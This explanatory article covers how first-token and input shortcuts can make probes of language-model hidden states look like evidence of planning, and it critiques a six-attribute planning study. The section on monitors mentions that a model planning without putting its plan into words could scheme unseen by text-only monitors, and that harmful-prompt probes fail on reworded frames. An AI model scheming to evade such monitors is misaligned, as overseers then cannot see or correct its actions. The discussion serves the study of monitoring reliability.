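# Confounds in probing experiments: how first-token shortcuts and other correlations can look like planning in language models

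## What a probe measures and what a claim of planning adds

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal activations carry. A researcher records the numbers that a trained network computes while it processes an input, then trains a much smaller classifier, the probe, to predict some property from those numbers alone. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 and 2016 of word embeddings (vectors that stand for single words) and of a neural translation system. The probes in those studies predicted linguistic properties, such as word forms and sentence structure.

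More recent work uses probes to predict features of text that a language model has not written yet. After the model has processed a prompt but before it has produced any output, a probe can often predict how long the answer will be, which animal will appear in a story, or which option the model will pick after several sentences of reasoning. Some researchers take this as evidence that the model plans its response, but the probe's accuracy can have other causes, several of which involve no plan.

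### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each position a layer adds two terms to the vector: the output of attention, which brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and the output of a small feed-forward network. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the step as

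$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l},$$

where $h_t^l$ is the hidden state at token position $t$ and layer $l$. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a prompt of 50 tokens yields 1,600 hidden states. Because attention only looks backwards, the last position of the prompt is the only one whose states can draw on the whole prompt, and most of the experiments on planning probe there.

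The model converts the final layer's state at that last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, while sampling picks at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. Probing experiments tend to use greedy decoding because each prompt then has only one response to label.

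### Training and scoring a probe

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) follow the usual method in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They fed a model thousands of prompts of one kind, such as requests for a story with an animal in it, and stored the hidden states of each prompt. They then let the model finish its response greedily and labeled the finished text with the target attribute, such as which of four animals the story featured. They split the pairs of hidden state and label into three parts in the ratio 60:20:20. In such a split, researchers train the probe on the first part, choose settings such as the layer on the second, and score the probe on the third, which they have held back until then. The language model stays fixed throughout.

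For each label, a linear probe multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the label with the highest total. With four labels and 4,096 numbers, the probe has about 16,000 weights. Dong and colleagues used a larger probe, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer, which is a set of intermediate units between the hidden state and the labels. Each unit has its own weighted sum. With 64 units, the MLP has about 262,000 weights. It can pick up combinations that a linear probe misses, such as a label that applies when exactly one of two features is present.

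A probe's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Belinkov imagines a probe that reaches 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. With $K$ equally common labels, blind guessing is right in $1/K$ of cases, which is 25% for four animals and 50% for a yes or no. If some labels are more common than others, the right comparison is the majority baseline, a rule that always names the most common label and can have very high accuracy. For example, in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses that degenerate into endless repetition. Only a few percent of responses do this, so a monitor that never raises an alarm is right nearly all the time.

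The chance level can also depend on how researchers build the labels. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes to predict which candidate answer a model was about to mention, at places selected because that candidate was wrong. With $K$ candidates, a probe that learned only to rule out the correct answer would score $1/(K-1)$, so they used this as the chance level instead of $1/K$. For five candidates, that raises it from 20% to 25%.

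### Why a good score is ambiguous

Under greedy decoding, the prompt $x$ determines the response, $y = F(x)$, and the response determines the attribute, $a = g(y)$. The attribute is therefore a function of the prompt, $a = g(F(x))$, before the model has written a word. So a probe can comfortably beat its baseline on the test examples even if the model has not worked out anything about its response in advance.

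The hidden state, in turn, preserves the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard models, for all but a vanishingly small set of parameter values, different prompts produce different final states at the last position. They also compared the states of 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs for each model, and found no two that were identical. In principle, one could therefore build a perfect probe for any attribute. It would recover the prompt from the hidden state, run a copy of the language model on that prompt, and check the output. We would learn nothing about planning from its 100% score, because the probe would do all the predicting itself.

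Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had already drawn the general conclusion for BERT, an older model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and reversible processing does not lose any, so the representations contain exactly as much information about a property as the sentence does. In the greedy case, this gives $I(A;R) = H(A)$, where $R$ is the hidden state and $A$ is the attribute, so the hidden state leaves no uncertainty about the attribute.

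Two qualifications apply. First, if the model samples, the prompt fixes only the probabilities of possible responses, and no probe can predict the random draws. Dong and colleagues suggest averaging the attribute over several responses, or training the probe to predict a distribution. Second, greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable on real hardware. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which one fixed prompt to Qwen3-8B gave a different response from token 58 onwards when it was processed in a batch of eight copies, though three larger batches changed nothing. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), computing with 32-bit numbers, which round less coarsely, removes nearly all of this variation. For probing, the variation adds some noise to the labels but does not undermine the argument.

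The remaining question is what form the information takes at a given position. A small probe trained on a few hundred examples cannot reconstruct the prompt and rerun the model. If it still predicts the attribute, the hidden state must contain something correlated with the attribute, in a form that a weighted sum, or a few dozen of them, can extract. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and admit that it is hard to define. They also argue, against the usual advice, for using the most accurate probe available, because it gives the tightest estimate of how much information is there. That is sound for measuring the amount of information. A claim about planning concerns its form, so a simpler probe seems better, because a more complex one may do computation that the model has not done.

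Even a simple probe can predict the attribute for several reasons. It may be detecting the next token, which the model computes from the hidden state at the end of the prompt and which may itself correlate with the attribute (a first-token shortcut). It may be detecting features of the prompt, such as topic, wording or difficulty, that tend to occur with one outcome more than another (an input shortcut). It may have memorised patterns in its training examples that happen to recur in the test examples. Or it may be detecting information about later output that neither the next token nor simple features of the prompt account for (forward-encoded information).

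A typical experiment may have only 360 training examples, each a list of 4,096 numbers. With so many more numbers per example than examples, even a linear probe can generally memorise any set of labels, including random ones. Testing on separate examples catches this only to the extent that they really differ from the training set, so some researchers also run control tasks with artificial labels.

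### Decodable, encoded beyond the obvious, used

Papers in this literature use the word "planning" for claims of quite different strength. The weakest claim is that the attribute is decodable, meaning that some probe beats the appropriate baseline on new examples. *ParaScopes* (2025) defines planning this way. Under its definition, planning exists at the scale of, say, a paragraph if information about the paragraph is decodable before the model generates it, whatever the mechanism. This definition can be tested directly, but *ParaScopes* concedes that a complex enough probe might use correlations to infer plans that are not there. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object more bluntly that a model needs no plan to always output the same token or to count 0, 2, 4, 6, even though its output is predictable many tokens ahead.

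A stronger claim is that the hidden state encodes information about the attribute that the next token and the prompt's simple features don't reveal. Dong and colleagues adopt part of this claim when they define planning as encoding long-term attributes independently of the immediate next token. To test the full claim, one can train one predictor on the next token and those prompt features, train another on the same inputs plus the hidden state, and measure how much the score improves. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Conditional probing* to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. When they conditioned on word identity, they found that parts of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested, so the adjustment can change conclusions. The predictors must be limited because, for the reason already given, the hidden state would always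 add whatever the baseline lacked if they were unlimited.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing it would change the model's later output. No probe score can establish this. Belinkov points out that the probe is trained separately from the model, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same features to make its own predictions. Hanna and Ameisen require two kinds of causal effect before they call something planning. The internal representation of a future word must cause the model to output that word some tokens later, and it must also cause the model to write a context that fits the word. For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that has planned "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, a representation of Austin may well be present early and may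 cause the last word, but the model doesn't need that representation to write "is".

In their repetition of the animal experiment, probes could predict the animal from hidden states at the end of the prompt, but what the probes read there had little effect on which animal appeared. On Llama-3-8B, the probes predicted which of four animals the next sentence would contain with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. (F1 combines the share of a label's cases that the probe finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct; blind guessing would give 0.25 at best.) They then replaced the hidden states at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, a technique called activation patching. The second prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested. The model could still attend to the earlier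 positions of the prompt, which were left unchanged, so the result does not exclude a plan stored elsewhere or spread over several positions.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that decodable information about the future may reflect anticipation, or may simply help with the current prediction. For example, a hidden state that represents a gloomy mood helps to choose the next word of a story and also happens to predict its ending.

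### What monitors need

These distinctions matter in practice to anyone who wants to know what a model is about to do. Probes are attractive as monitors because they require little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes preparing probes to catch misuse of Google's models, explains that the model already computes its activations, so only the probe itself adds computation. Hanna and Ameisen add a safety reason to look inside a model: if it plans without putting the plan into words, it could scheme without alerting monitors that read only its text.

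For a monitor that only raises alarms, decodability is enough as long as the correlation behind it holds wherever the monitor runs. That correlation tends to fail when the probe relies on shortcuts in the input. Wang and colleagues tested probes that classify prompts, not later output, as malicious or harmless. Accuracy was above 98% on data like the training data but fell to between 0 and 43% on two unseen collections of malicious prompts. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data. The probes had learned the phrasing of malicious requests, so they recognised only 8 to 37% of prompts as harmless when the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence frame, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread".

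Timing also matters. De Negri and colleagues point out that, on the standard measures, a probe that fires only once a failure is visible in the text scores as well as one that fires before the failure begins. In the model Apertus-8B-Instruct, probes at every layer separated repetitive responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Yet the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the repetition as the probe at the worst layer. A probe that reads only the next token has an extreme form of the same weakness, since its warning comes only one token ahead.

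Intervening on a response requires a stronger claim than warning about it. An operator who hopes to redirect a response by editing the hidden state relies on the strongest claim, that the model uses the edited information, because editing information the model does not use does not change the response.

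## Yes or no in two languages: the first-token shortcut worked through

Dong and colleagues illustrate the first-token shortcut with a model that answers yes-or-no questions in French or English, matching the language of the question. A probe on the hidden state that produces the first token may seem to predict "oui" or "non" for French questions and "yes" or "no" for English ones, when it has only detected the language. They give no figures, but hypothetical ones show how large the effect can be.

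Suppose a researcher asks the model 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 500 in French and 500 in English, and the model answers yes to half the questions in each language. It gives a one-sentence reason before each answer. Every French reason begins with "La" and every English one with "The", so the first token is never the answer itself. The target attribute has four labels ("oui", "non", "yes" and "no") with 250 responses each, so blind guessing is right 25% of the time.

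A probe that detects only the language can do no better than predict one answer for each language, for example "oui" for every French question and "yes" for every English one. It is then right on 250 of the 500 French questions and 250 of the 500 English ones. This accuracy of 50% is twice the chance level for the four possible answers, but within each language it is no better than chance, because the probe has no information about whether the answer will be affirmative.

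This shortcut is easy to correct for. If the researcher merges the labels into "affirmative" and "negative", the same probe scores 50%, which is chance. But this works only because the researcher knows about the shortcut in advance. In a real experiment, the first token may correlate with the attribute in ways that nobody has thought of, so researchers need methods that work without identifying the correlation.

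### Splitting the information in two

The chain rule of information theory separates what the first token reveals about the attribute from what the hidden state adds:

$$I(H, Y_1; G) = I(Y_1; G) + I(H; G \mid Y_1).$$

Here $H$ is the hidden state, $Y_1$ is the first token of the response and $G$ is the target attribute. $I(A;B)$ is the mutual information between $A$ and $B$, the average amount by which learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The vertical bar means "given". The left side is what the hidden state and the first token together reveal about the attribute, and $I(Y_1;G)$ is what the first token reveals alone. $I(H;G \mid Y_1)$ is what the hidden state adds once the first token is known, and it is the only term that can be forward-encoded information.

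In the two-language example, four equally common labels give 2 bits of uncertainty. The first token, "La" or "The", cuts the four possibilities to two, so $I(Y_1;G)$ is 1 bit. The language-only probe adds no information beyond the first token, so the last term is 0 bits. The other bit, whether the answer is affirmative, remains unknown. A probe that also predicted whether the answer is affirmative would score 100%, and its last term would be 1 bit.

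These figures make sense only if $H$ stands for what the probe reads from the hidden state. The complete state already fixes the attribute under greedy decoding, so using it as $H$ would make the last term 1 bit regardless of what the model had computed. If $H$ is the probe's prediction, the chain rule holds exactly. This arithmetic is less safe with usable information, the amount that a limited family of probes can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) lists as a limitation that usable information does not in general obey the additive rules of Shannon's theory.

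Estimates in bits also need care. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed blocks of hidden states into at most 1,024 codes and estimated mutual information by counting how often codes occurred together. The number of codes limits how high the estimate can go, and the compression discards information, so they use the estimates only to compare conditions within one experiment and do not treat the absolute value as a measure of planning.

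Even if the last term were exact, it might not reflect forward-encoded information, because the probe may have relied on the wording of the prompt or on the response's second token.

### A first token that is right 80% of the time

Most shortcuts are less clear-cut than a change of language. In another invented case, a test set has 1,000 responses, of which 500 end by agreeing with a statement in the prompt and 500 end by disagreeing. Of the 500 responses that begin with "Indeed", 400 end in agreement, and of the 500 that begin with "However", 400 end in disagreement. Someone who sees only the first token can therefore predict the verdict with 80% accuracy.

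A probe on the hidden state scores 86%. Against a chance level of 50% that is a gain of 36 points, but the next token alone accounts for 30 of them. To judge the rest we need to know where the probe is right. Suppose its predictions for the "However" responses are as follows, with a mirror image for "Indeed":

| | Response disagrees | Response agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts disagreement | 370 | 40 |
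| Probe predicts agreement | 30 | 60 |

The probe is right in 430 of 500 cases, or 86%. It identifies 60 of the 100 responses that go against their opening, whereas a probe that read only the first token would identify none of them.

The chain rule turns this into bits. If the likelier of two outcomes has probability $p$, the uncertainty is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The verdict has 1 bit of uncertainty before the first token and $h(0.8) = 0.72$ bits after it, so the first token supplies 0.28 bits. After "However", the probe's predictions of disagreement are right 370 times in 410, which leaves 0.46 bits, and its predictions of agreement are right 60 times in 90, which leaves 0.92 bits. The weighted average of the remaining uncertainty is 0.54 bits, so the probe adds 0.18 bits to the first token's 0.28. A researcher who ignored the first token would credit the probe with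 0.42 bits, more than twice as much as it adds.

### A baseline that sees only the first token

The most direct test is to train a predictor that uses only the first token. The researcher runs the model on every prompt and records the first token and the finished response's label. She uses the training examples to build a table of the most common label for each first token, then scores the table on the same test examples as the probe. In the two-language example, the table scores 50%, the same as the probe.

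*Future Lens* (2023), a study of how well single hidden states predict later tokens, included a similar baseline. It used a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. The model was built from 900,000 documents and was correct 20.1% of the time. Pimentel and colleagues describe the general form, which they call a control function. It is a baseline computed from the representation itself, so it can contain no more information than the representation does. The first token fits this pattern at the final layer, where greedy decoding computes it directly from the hidden state. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, compared their classification probes with random guessing.

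Subtracting one score from the other can still mislead. A hidden state might encode only whether the response will go against its opening. In the invented test set, 100 of these exceptions end in agreement and 100 in disagreement, so the state alone predicts the verdict with 50% accuracy, 30 points below the baseline. Together with the first token, it predicts the verdict perfectly. Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing for such cases. Both of its predictors receive the first token, so the hidden state has to supply only the information that the token lacks. The probe in this example would have to be an MLP, because a linear probe can't capture how the opening and the exception combine to determine the verdict.

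A first-token baseline also leaves out the scores of the tokens the model didn't choose, which the hidden state contains. If "However" scored only slightly higher than "Indeed", the response may be more likely to end in agreement than if the gap were large. A probe that uses this gap would outperform the baseline without any information about later text. A stricter baseline would therefore receive the model's next-token probabilities as well as the chosen token.

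### Comparing responses with the same first token

A researcher can also hold the first token constant by comparing only responses that share it. She groups the test responses by first token, drops every group in which all responses have the same label, and scores the probe within each remaining group. The chance level must also be calculated within each group. Among the "However" responses, a rule that always predicts disagreement is right 80% of the time, so a probe that detects only the first token can have high plain accuracy. If she instead averages the accuracy on the two labels, the rule scores 50%, because it is right about every disagreement and wrong about every agreement, while the probe in the table scores 76%.

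A researcher can test whether such a result could be luck by keeping the probe's predictions and randomly shuffling the true labels only among responses with the same first token. This preserves the link between first token and label but destroys any further link between hidden state and label. She does this 999 times, say, scoring the predictions against the shuffled labels each time, and counts the shuffled scores that match or beat the real one. If there are none, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call this a local permutation test and prove that it is valid when the variable held constant takes discrete values, as tokens do. The same shuffling can also serve as a formal control task if the researcher retrains the probe on the shuffled labels.

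In the two-language example, shuffling the answers within each language leaves the score at about 50%. For the "However" and "Indeed" responses, shuffling within each opening word lowers the score from 86% to about 69%. This is below the first-token baseline of 80% because the probe sometimes predicts the less common answer for an opening word, and most of those predictions are wrong after shuffling.

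The main practical limit is sparse groups. Responses to varied questions open with many different tokens, and a group with one member has nothing to shuffle. Dropping small groups restricts the conclusion to responses with common openings. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that doesn't need exact groups. It makes some permutations more likely than others, so that the shuffled data keep the original dependence on the controlled variable, which can be a long vector. In a probing experiment, that vector could represent the first token's meaning, so that the test treats openings with similar meanings as similar. But the researcher has to estimate how the attribute depends on the opening, and errors in that estimate can produce false positives.

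Grouping can also create a correlation between things that are otherwise unrelated. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives the example of two independent diseases, either of which is enough to put a patient in hospital. Among hospital patients, having one disease makes the other less likely. A first token can likewise have several causes. Suppose that half of the prompts are formal, independently of the verdict, and that a response begins with "However" if the prompt is formal or the verdict is disagreement. Then every "However" response to an informal prompt disagrees, while those to formal prompts are evenly split. A probe that uses only the prompt's formality therefore beats chance within the "However" group, even though formality doesn't predict the verdict in the full data. Conditional probing would attribute the same spurious gain to the hidden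 state.

### Forcing the same opening on every response

A researcher can remove the differences between first tokens instead of adjusting for them. In every prompt, she instructs the model to begin with the same words, for example "Step 1:", and she discards responses that do not comply. She labels the new responses and trains the probe on the hidden states at the end of the new prompts. The model is about to write "Step" in every case, so $I(Y_1;G)$ is zero and the next token cannot contribute to the score.

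Dong and colleagues used this opening when they probed for the number of steps in a solution. For multiple-choice questions, they used a looser instruction, which required the model to explain its choice in one short sentence before selecting an option. This keeps the answer out of the first token, but the opening words can still vary with the question and correlate with the answer. In one of their examples, the response begins "He wants to be around people" and ends with the option "populated areas". They also discarded stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words, but other words that tend to occur with that animal could still appear there.

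A researcher can also insert the opening into the response directly, but she then has to probe inside the forced opening, at a position where the next forced token is also the one the model predicts. Inserting the opening doesn't change the hidden state at the end of the prompt, because attention only runs backwards, so that state still encodes the token the model would have generated. Probing at the last forced token doesn't work either, because the model generates the following token freely and the probe can use the shortcut again.

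The labels must come from the new responses because a forced token can change what follows. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", followed by either the correct or the wrong article. After the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters wrote the expected noun in over 80% of cases. After the wrong one, even the best models wrote it in only 30 to 40%. In a counting task, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models tended to write "1" after a forced "is", even when the numbers in the prompt gave a different result. Labels from the original responses would have been wrong in many of these cases.

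Forcing a response to open with set words can also change the rest of it. A model that has to begin with "Step 1:" may work through a problem it would otherwise have answered at once, so the result applies only to responses with that opening.

### What the later tokens give away

All three methods deal with only the first token, but the state may also contain information about the second and third. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes on ordinary text predicted tokens less accurately the further ahead they were, and at eight tokens ahead the probes were no longer clearly better than a word-frequency baseline. An attribute that shows in the fourth word of a response could thus leak into the state at the end of the prompt even if every response starts with the same token. Such information can build up quickly. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, probes recovered the final answer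 with 18% accuracy sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

One remedy is to give the baseline the first $k$ tokens instead of one, or to group responses by their first $k$ tokens. But the groups shrink fast as $k$ grows. With ten plausible tokens at each position, there are 1,000 possible three-token openings, as many as there are prompts in the examples above. And if $k$ is large enough, the baseline includes the answer itself. The choice of $k$ should therefore depend on the claim being tested. A probe that beats a three-token baseline has information about the response beyond its first three tokens, but a researcher interested in plans for whole paragraphs would need a much larger $k$ than one interested in the end of a sentence.

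### When the opening is part of the plan

So far we have treated the first token as a nuisance that happens to correlate with the attribute. But a model may write "However" because it plans to disagree. The first token is then a mediator, a variable on the causal path between a cause and its effect. The plan produces "However", which leads to the disagreement. A researcher who removes everything the first token explains also removes part of the plan's effect. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this mistake over-control bias.

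The mistake cannot be detected from the counts alone, because the same table of openings and verdicts could arise if a controversial topic made both "However" and disagreement more likely, with no plan involved. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on a software library for causal analysis, gives an example in which the true effect is 10. An analyst who adjusts for a mediator, mistaking it for a common cause, gets an estimate of zero with a narrow margin of error. The data contain no sign of the error, so the analyst can correct it only with outside knowledge or an experiment.

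Hanna and Ameisen provide a real case, with evidence from interventions. They broke down the activations of Qwen-3 models into features, components that each tend to respond to one concept, and found those that represented the upcoming noun, such as "accountant". When a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed to write "an", multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not. The interventions had almost no effect on "a", the more common article. At least for "an", the first token depended in part on a noun the model had not yet written.

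Now suppose the target attribute is whether that noun begins with a vowel sound. If the model's grammar is correct, the article fully determines the attribute. The first-token baseline scores 100%, the last term of the chain rule is zero, and a comparison within the "an" group is impossible because every response in it has the same label. These tests therefore find no forward-encoded information about the attribute in the hidden state, even though the upcoming noun determined the model's choice of article.

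Researchers' definitions of planning conflict on this point. Dong and colleagues require independence from the next token, which rules out the article case. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) instead requires that the internal representation of a future token influence the tokens written before it, which makes the choice of "an" a typical sign of planning. The independence requirement seems too strict as a definition, since a plan should sometimes affect the next word, but it works better as a conservative test. If a probe still succeeds after the researcher has accounted for the first token, the next token doesn't fully explain the result. If the probe fails, the model may have no plan or may already be acting on one.

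Forcing the opening words avoids some of this difficulty because it breaks the link between plan and first token instead of subtracting what the two share. If a plan survives the forced words, it can still show in the rest of the response. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a plan survived when a model wrote the expected noun even after the wrong article. But the job description was still in the prompt, so the model could equally have worked out the noun afresh after the article. To find out whether an opening comes from a plan, a researcher has to change the representation of the later attribute and see whether the opening changes too.

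## Six attributes of a response read before its first token

Dong and colleagues give the two-language example while explaining the design of a much larger experiment. They trained probes to predict six attributes of a response from the hidden states that produce its first token, and the probes did better than chance on every attribute. They concluded that models plan at least part of a response when they read the prompt. In a summary for lay readers, they go further and write that chatbots create "secret blueprints" before writing.

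The six prompts are meant to prevent first-token shortcuts, but only one comes close to holding the first token constant, and some of the others allow the answer to appear within a few words.

### Six tasks and eight models

Two of the attributes concern the structure of the response, two concern its content, and two concern whether it agrees with the facts.

| Attribute | Instruction to the chat models | Label | Datasets |
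|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | None | Number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Reasoning steps | Solve step by step, starting with "Step 1:" | Number of steps, at most 8 | GSM8K, MATH |
| Animal in a story | Add one sentence that introduces a new animal character | One of four animals | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain in one short sentence, then choose | One of five options | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
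| Answer correctness | Write an analysis, then choose | Right or wrong | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Factual stance | Discuss in one short sentence, then express support or doubt | Stance fits the facts or not | CREAK, FEVER |

Dong and colleagues call the fifth attribute "answer confidence", but its label only records whether the model chose the correct option. The sixth attribute's label is 1 if the model agrees with a true statement or disagrees with a false one. Both labels depend on the facts as well as the response, so a probe might predict them partly from how hard the question is.

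The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each came in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat version, trained further to follow instructions. The prompts for the base models contained a few worked examples, though the length prompt also served as a plain list of questions and answers.

For each task and model, the researchers trained MLP probes of eleven sizes, from 1 to 1,024 units, on every layer. A model with 32 layers had 352 combinations of size and layer. They report the test score of the best combination, averaged over three training runs. They do not say explicitly that they chose it on the validation set, and choosing it on the test set would inflate the scores. With 200 test examples and two equally common labels, the best of 352 independent random guessers would typically be right about 60%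 of the time. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make similar predictions, so the inflation here would be smaller.

### How accurate the predictions were

For length and reasoning steps, Dong and colleagues report correlations between predicted and actual values. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the responses in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. For the "new data" columns, they trained the probe on UltraChat and tested it on AlpacaEval, or trained it on GSM8K and tested it on MATH.

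| Model | Length | Length, new data | Steps | Steps, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
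| Llama-3-8B | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

They also report Kendall's correlation, which is easier to picture because it compares responses in pairs. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct it was 0.66 on length, which means that, leaving ties aside, the probe correctly picked the longer of two responses 83% of the time. On the new dataset this fell to 73%, and for the base model Llama-2-7B it was about 58%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

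The researchers infer that base models already encode content and behavior, while fine-tuning has to reinforce structure. The length scores fit this inference, but the scores for reasoning steps mostly don't, since the base version of Qwen2-7B slightly outscored its chat version, and on the new dataset every base model matched or beat its chat counterpart. Even the length scores have a simpler explanation. Developers train chat models to answer certain kinds of request in certain ways, so the length of a chat model's response may be easier to guess from the request.

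A probe can also rank responses roughly correctly but predict their values poorly. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on MATH, the rank correlation was 0.47, but Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was only 0.12. Dong and colleagues suggest, among other uses, scheduling computing time by predicted length or number of steps, which would require accurate values as well as the right order.

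On the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing for both base and chat models, and they still did so on the second dataset. The researchers balanced the labels, so a majority baseline would do no better than random guessing.

For length and the animal, the researchers also compared chat models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families. Probes on larger models generally scored higher within a family, but size predicted scores poorly across families. The fitted trend had a slope of 0.019 in F1 for the animal and 0.042 in rank correlation for length. Larger models also tend to have longer hidden states (8,192 numbers in Llama-2-70B, against 4,096 in Llama-2-7B), which give a probe more inputs, so the higher scores need not mean more planning. The researchers left out the two behavior attributes because larger models answered correctly so consistently that balanced data were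 hard to obtain.

In another comparison, Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, or to name the animal they would write about. The base models did about as badly as random guessing or worse, and the chat models did only slightly better, far below the probes. Dong and colleagues take this as a gap between implicit planning and explicit self-awareness. But the probes had learned typical response lengths for various prompts from many labeled examples, and the chat models received no such examples. The estimates also came from separate runs with a different prompt, so a model could have estimated its response to that prompt well and still scored badly. A probe could therefore outperform the models' own estimates without access to any plan.

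### Planning as independence from the next token

Dong and colleagues use two definitions of planning. In their method section, a model exhibits response planning if a probe on the prompt's hidden states predicts an attribute of the response better than trivially. This only requires the attribute to be decodable, which is the weakest claim distinguished earlier. In their discussion of shortcuts, they also require independence, meaning the attribute "shouldn't be directly inferable from the very next token".

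In the chain rule's notation, the second definition requires $I(Y_1;G) = 0$. This condition involves only the responses and their labels, so anyone with the responses can check it without a probe by counting how often each label follows each first token. If each label's share is the same after every first token, the condition holds, and any success the probe has must come from something other than the first token. Dong and colleagues don't report these counts. They rely on the wording of the prompts and on filtering out some responses to make the condition true.

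Dong and colleagues used the same prompts in the first version of the paper, in February 2025, before they added the discussion of shortcuts. That version required an attribute that the first token can't determine, but it did not mention spurious correlations. This requirement is weaker than independence. For instance, in the invented "However" and "Indeed" example, the first token predicts the verdict with 80% accuracy even though it doesn't determine it.

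### Testing the constraints

The instruction to begin with "Step 1:" is the tightest constraint if every response obeys it. The filters listed for this task remove responses with more than eight steps but don't check how a response opens, so a few that open differently may have remained.

The words after the colon are not constrained, however. One of the paper's sample solutions begins "Step 1: Write down the information", and another begins "Step 1: Substitute: 12(50/60)". The second is the whole calculation for a simple question about an hourly wage, so a reader can already guess that few steps will follow. A hidden state that encodes the fifth or sixth token of the response could therefore help predict the number of steps. A hidden state that only encodes how complicated the problem is could also help, and no constraint on the opening can prevent that.

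"Explain first" is a much looser instruction. In the "populated areas" example, the question is where someone named Sammy might go to find people. The first word of the response, "He", gives no information about the answer, but the explanation then names "a populated area", which identifies the answer before the option letter, B, appears. The probe therefore has to predict about a dozen words ahead, to the point where the explanation names the answer, rather than to the end of the response.

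For the base models, the distance can be much shorter. One worked example in their prompt asks what sanctions did to a school's efforts to change. Its answer begins "The sanctions ignore the school's reform efforts", so the correct option, A ("ignore"), is the third word. A base model that imitates this example will often name its choice almost at once.

The leak is less serious in this task because the label is the letter of the chosen option, and the correct word can appear next to any letter. A probe that detects only that the model is about to write "ignore" can't distinguish label A from label D. For the probe to succeed, the hidden state must also encode the option's position in the list. The model may well encode the position when it copies a word from the list, but the shortcut still requires one more step than in the two-language example.

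Dong and colleagues also excluded responses with "answers at sentence start". They presumably mean the start of the response, since a literal reading would exclude their own example, in which "B) populated areas" starts a new sentence. Such a filter removes responses in which the model ignores the instruction and answers immediately, but it keeps explanations that contain the answer.

The prompts for the two behavior attributes have the same weakness. In a sample response to a question about amino acids, a base model begins "Histidine is the only amino acid" and ends by choosing histidine, so the analysis that should have delayed the choice reveals it at the start. The label is whether the choice is correct, which the word "Histidine" doesn't reveal by itself, so this leak probably helps a probe less than it would if the label were the choice. In the stance task, one worked example responds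 to a statement about Pink Floyd concerts with "This contradicts known concert admission practices". The second word shows that the response will not support the statement. If a base model follows this pattern, the probe can get the stance from the first two words and then only needs to detect whether the statement is true.

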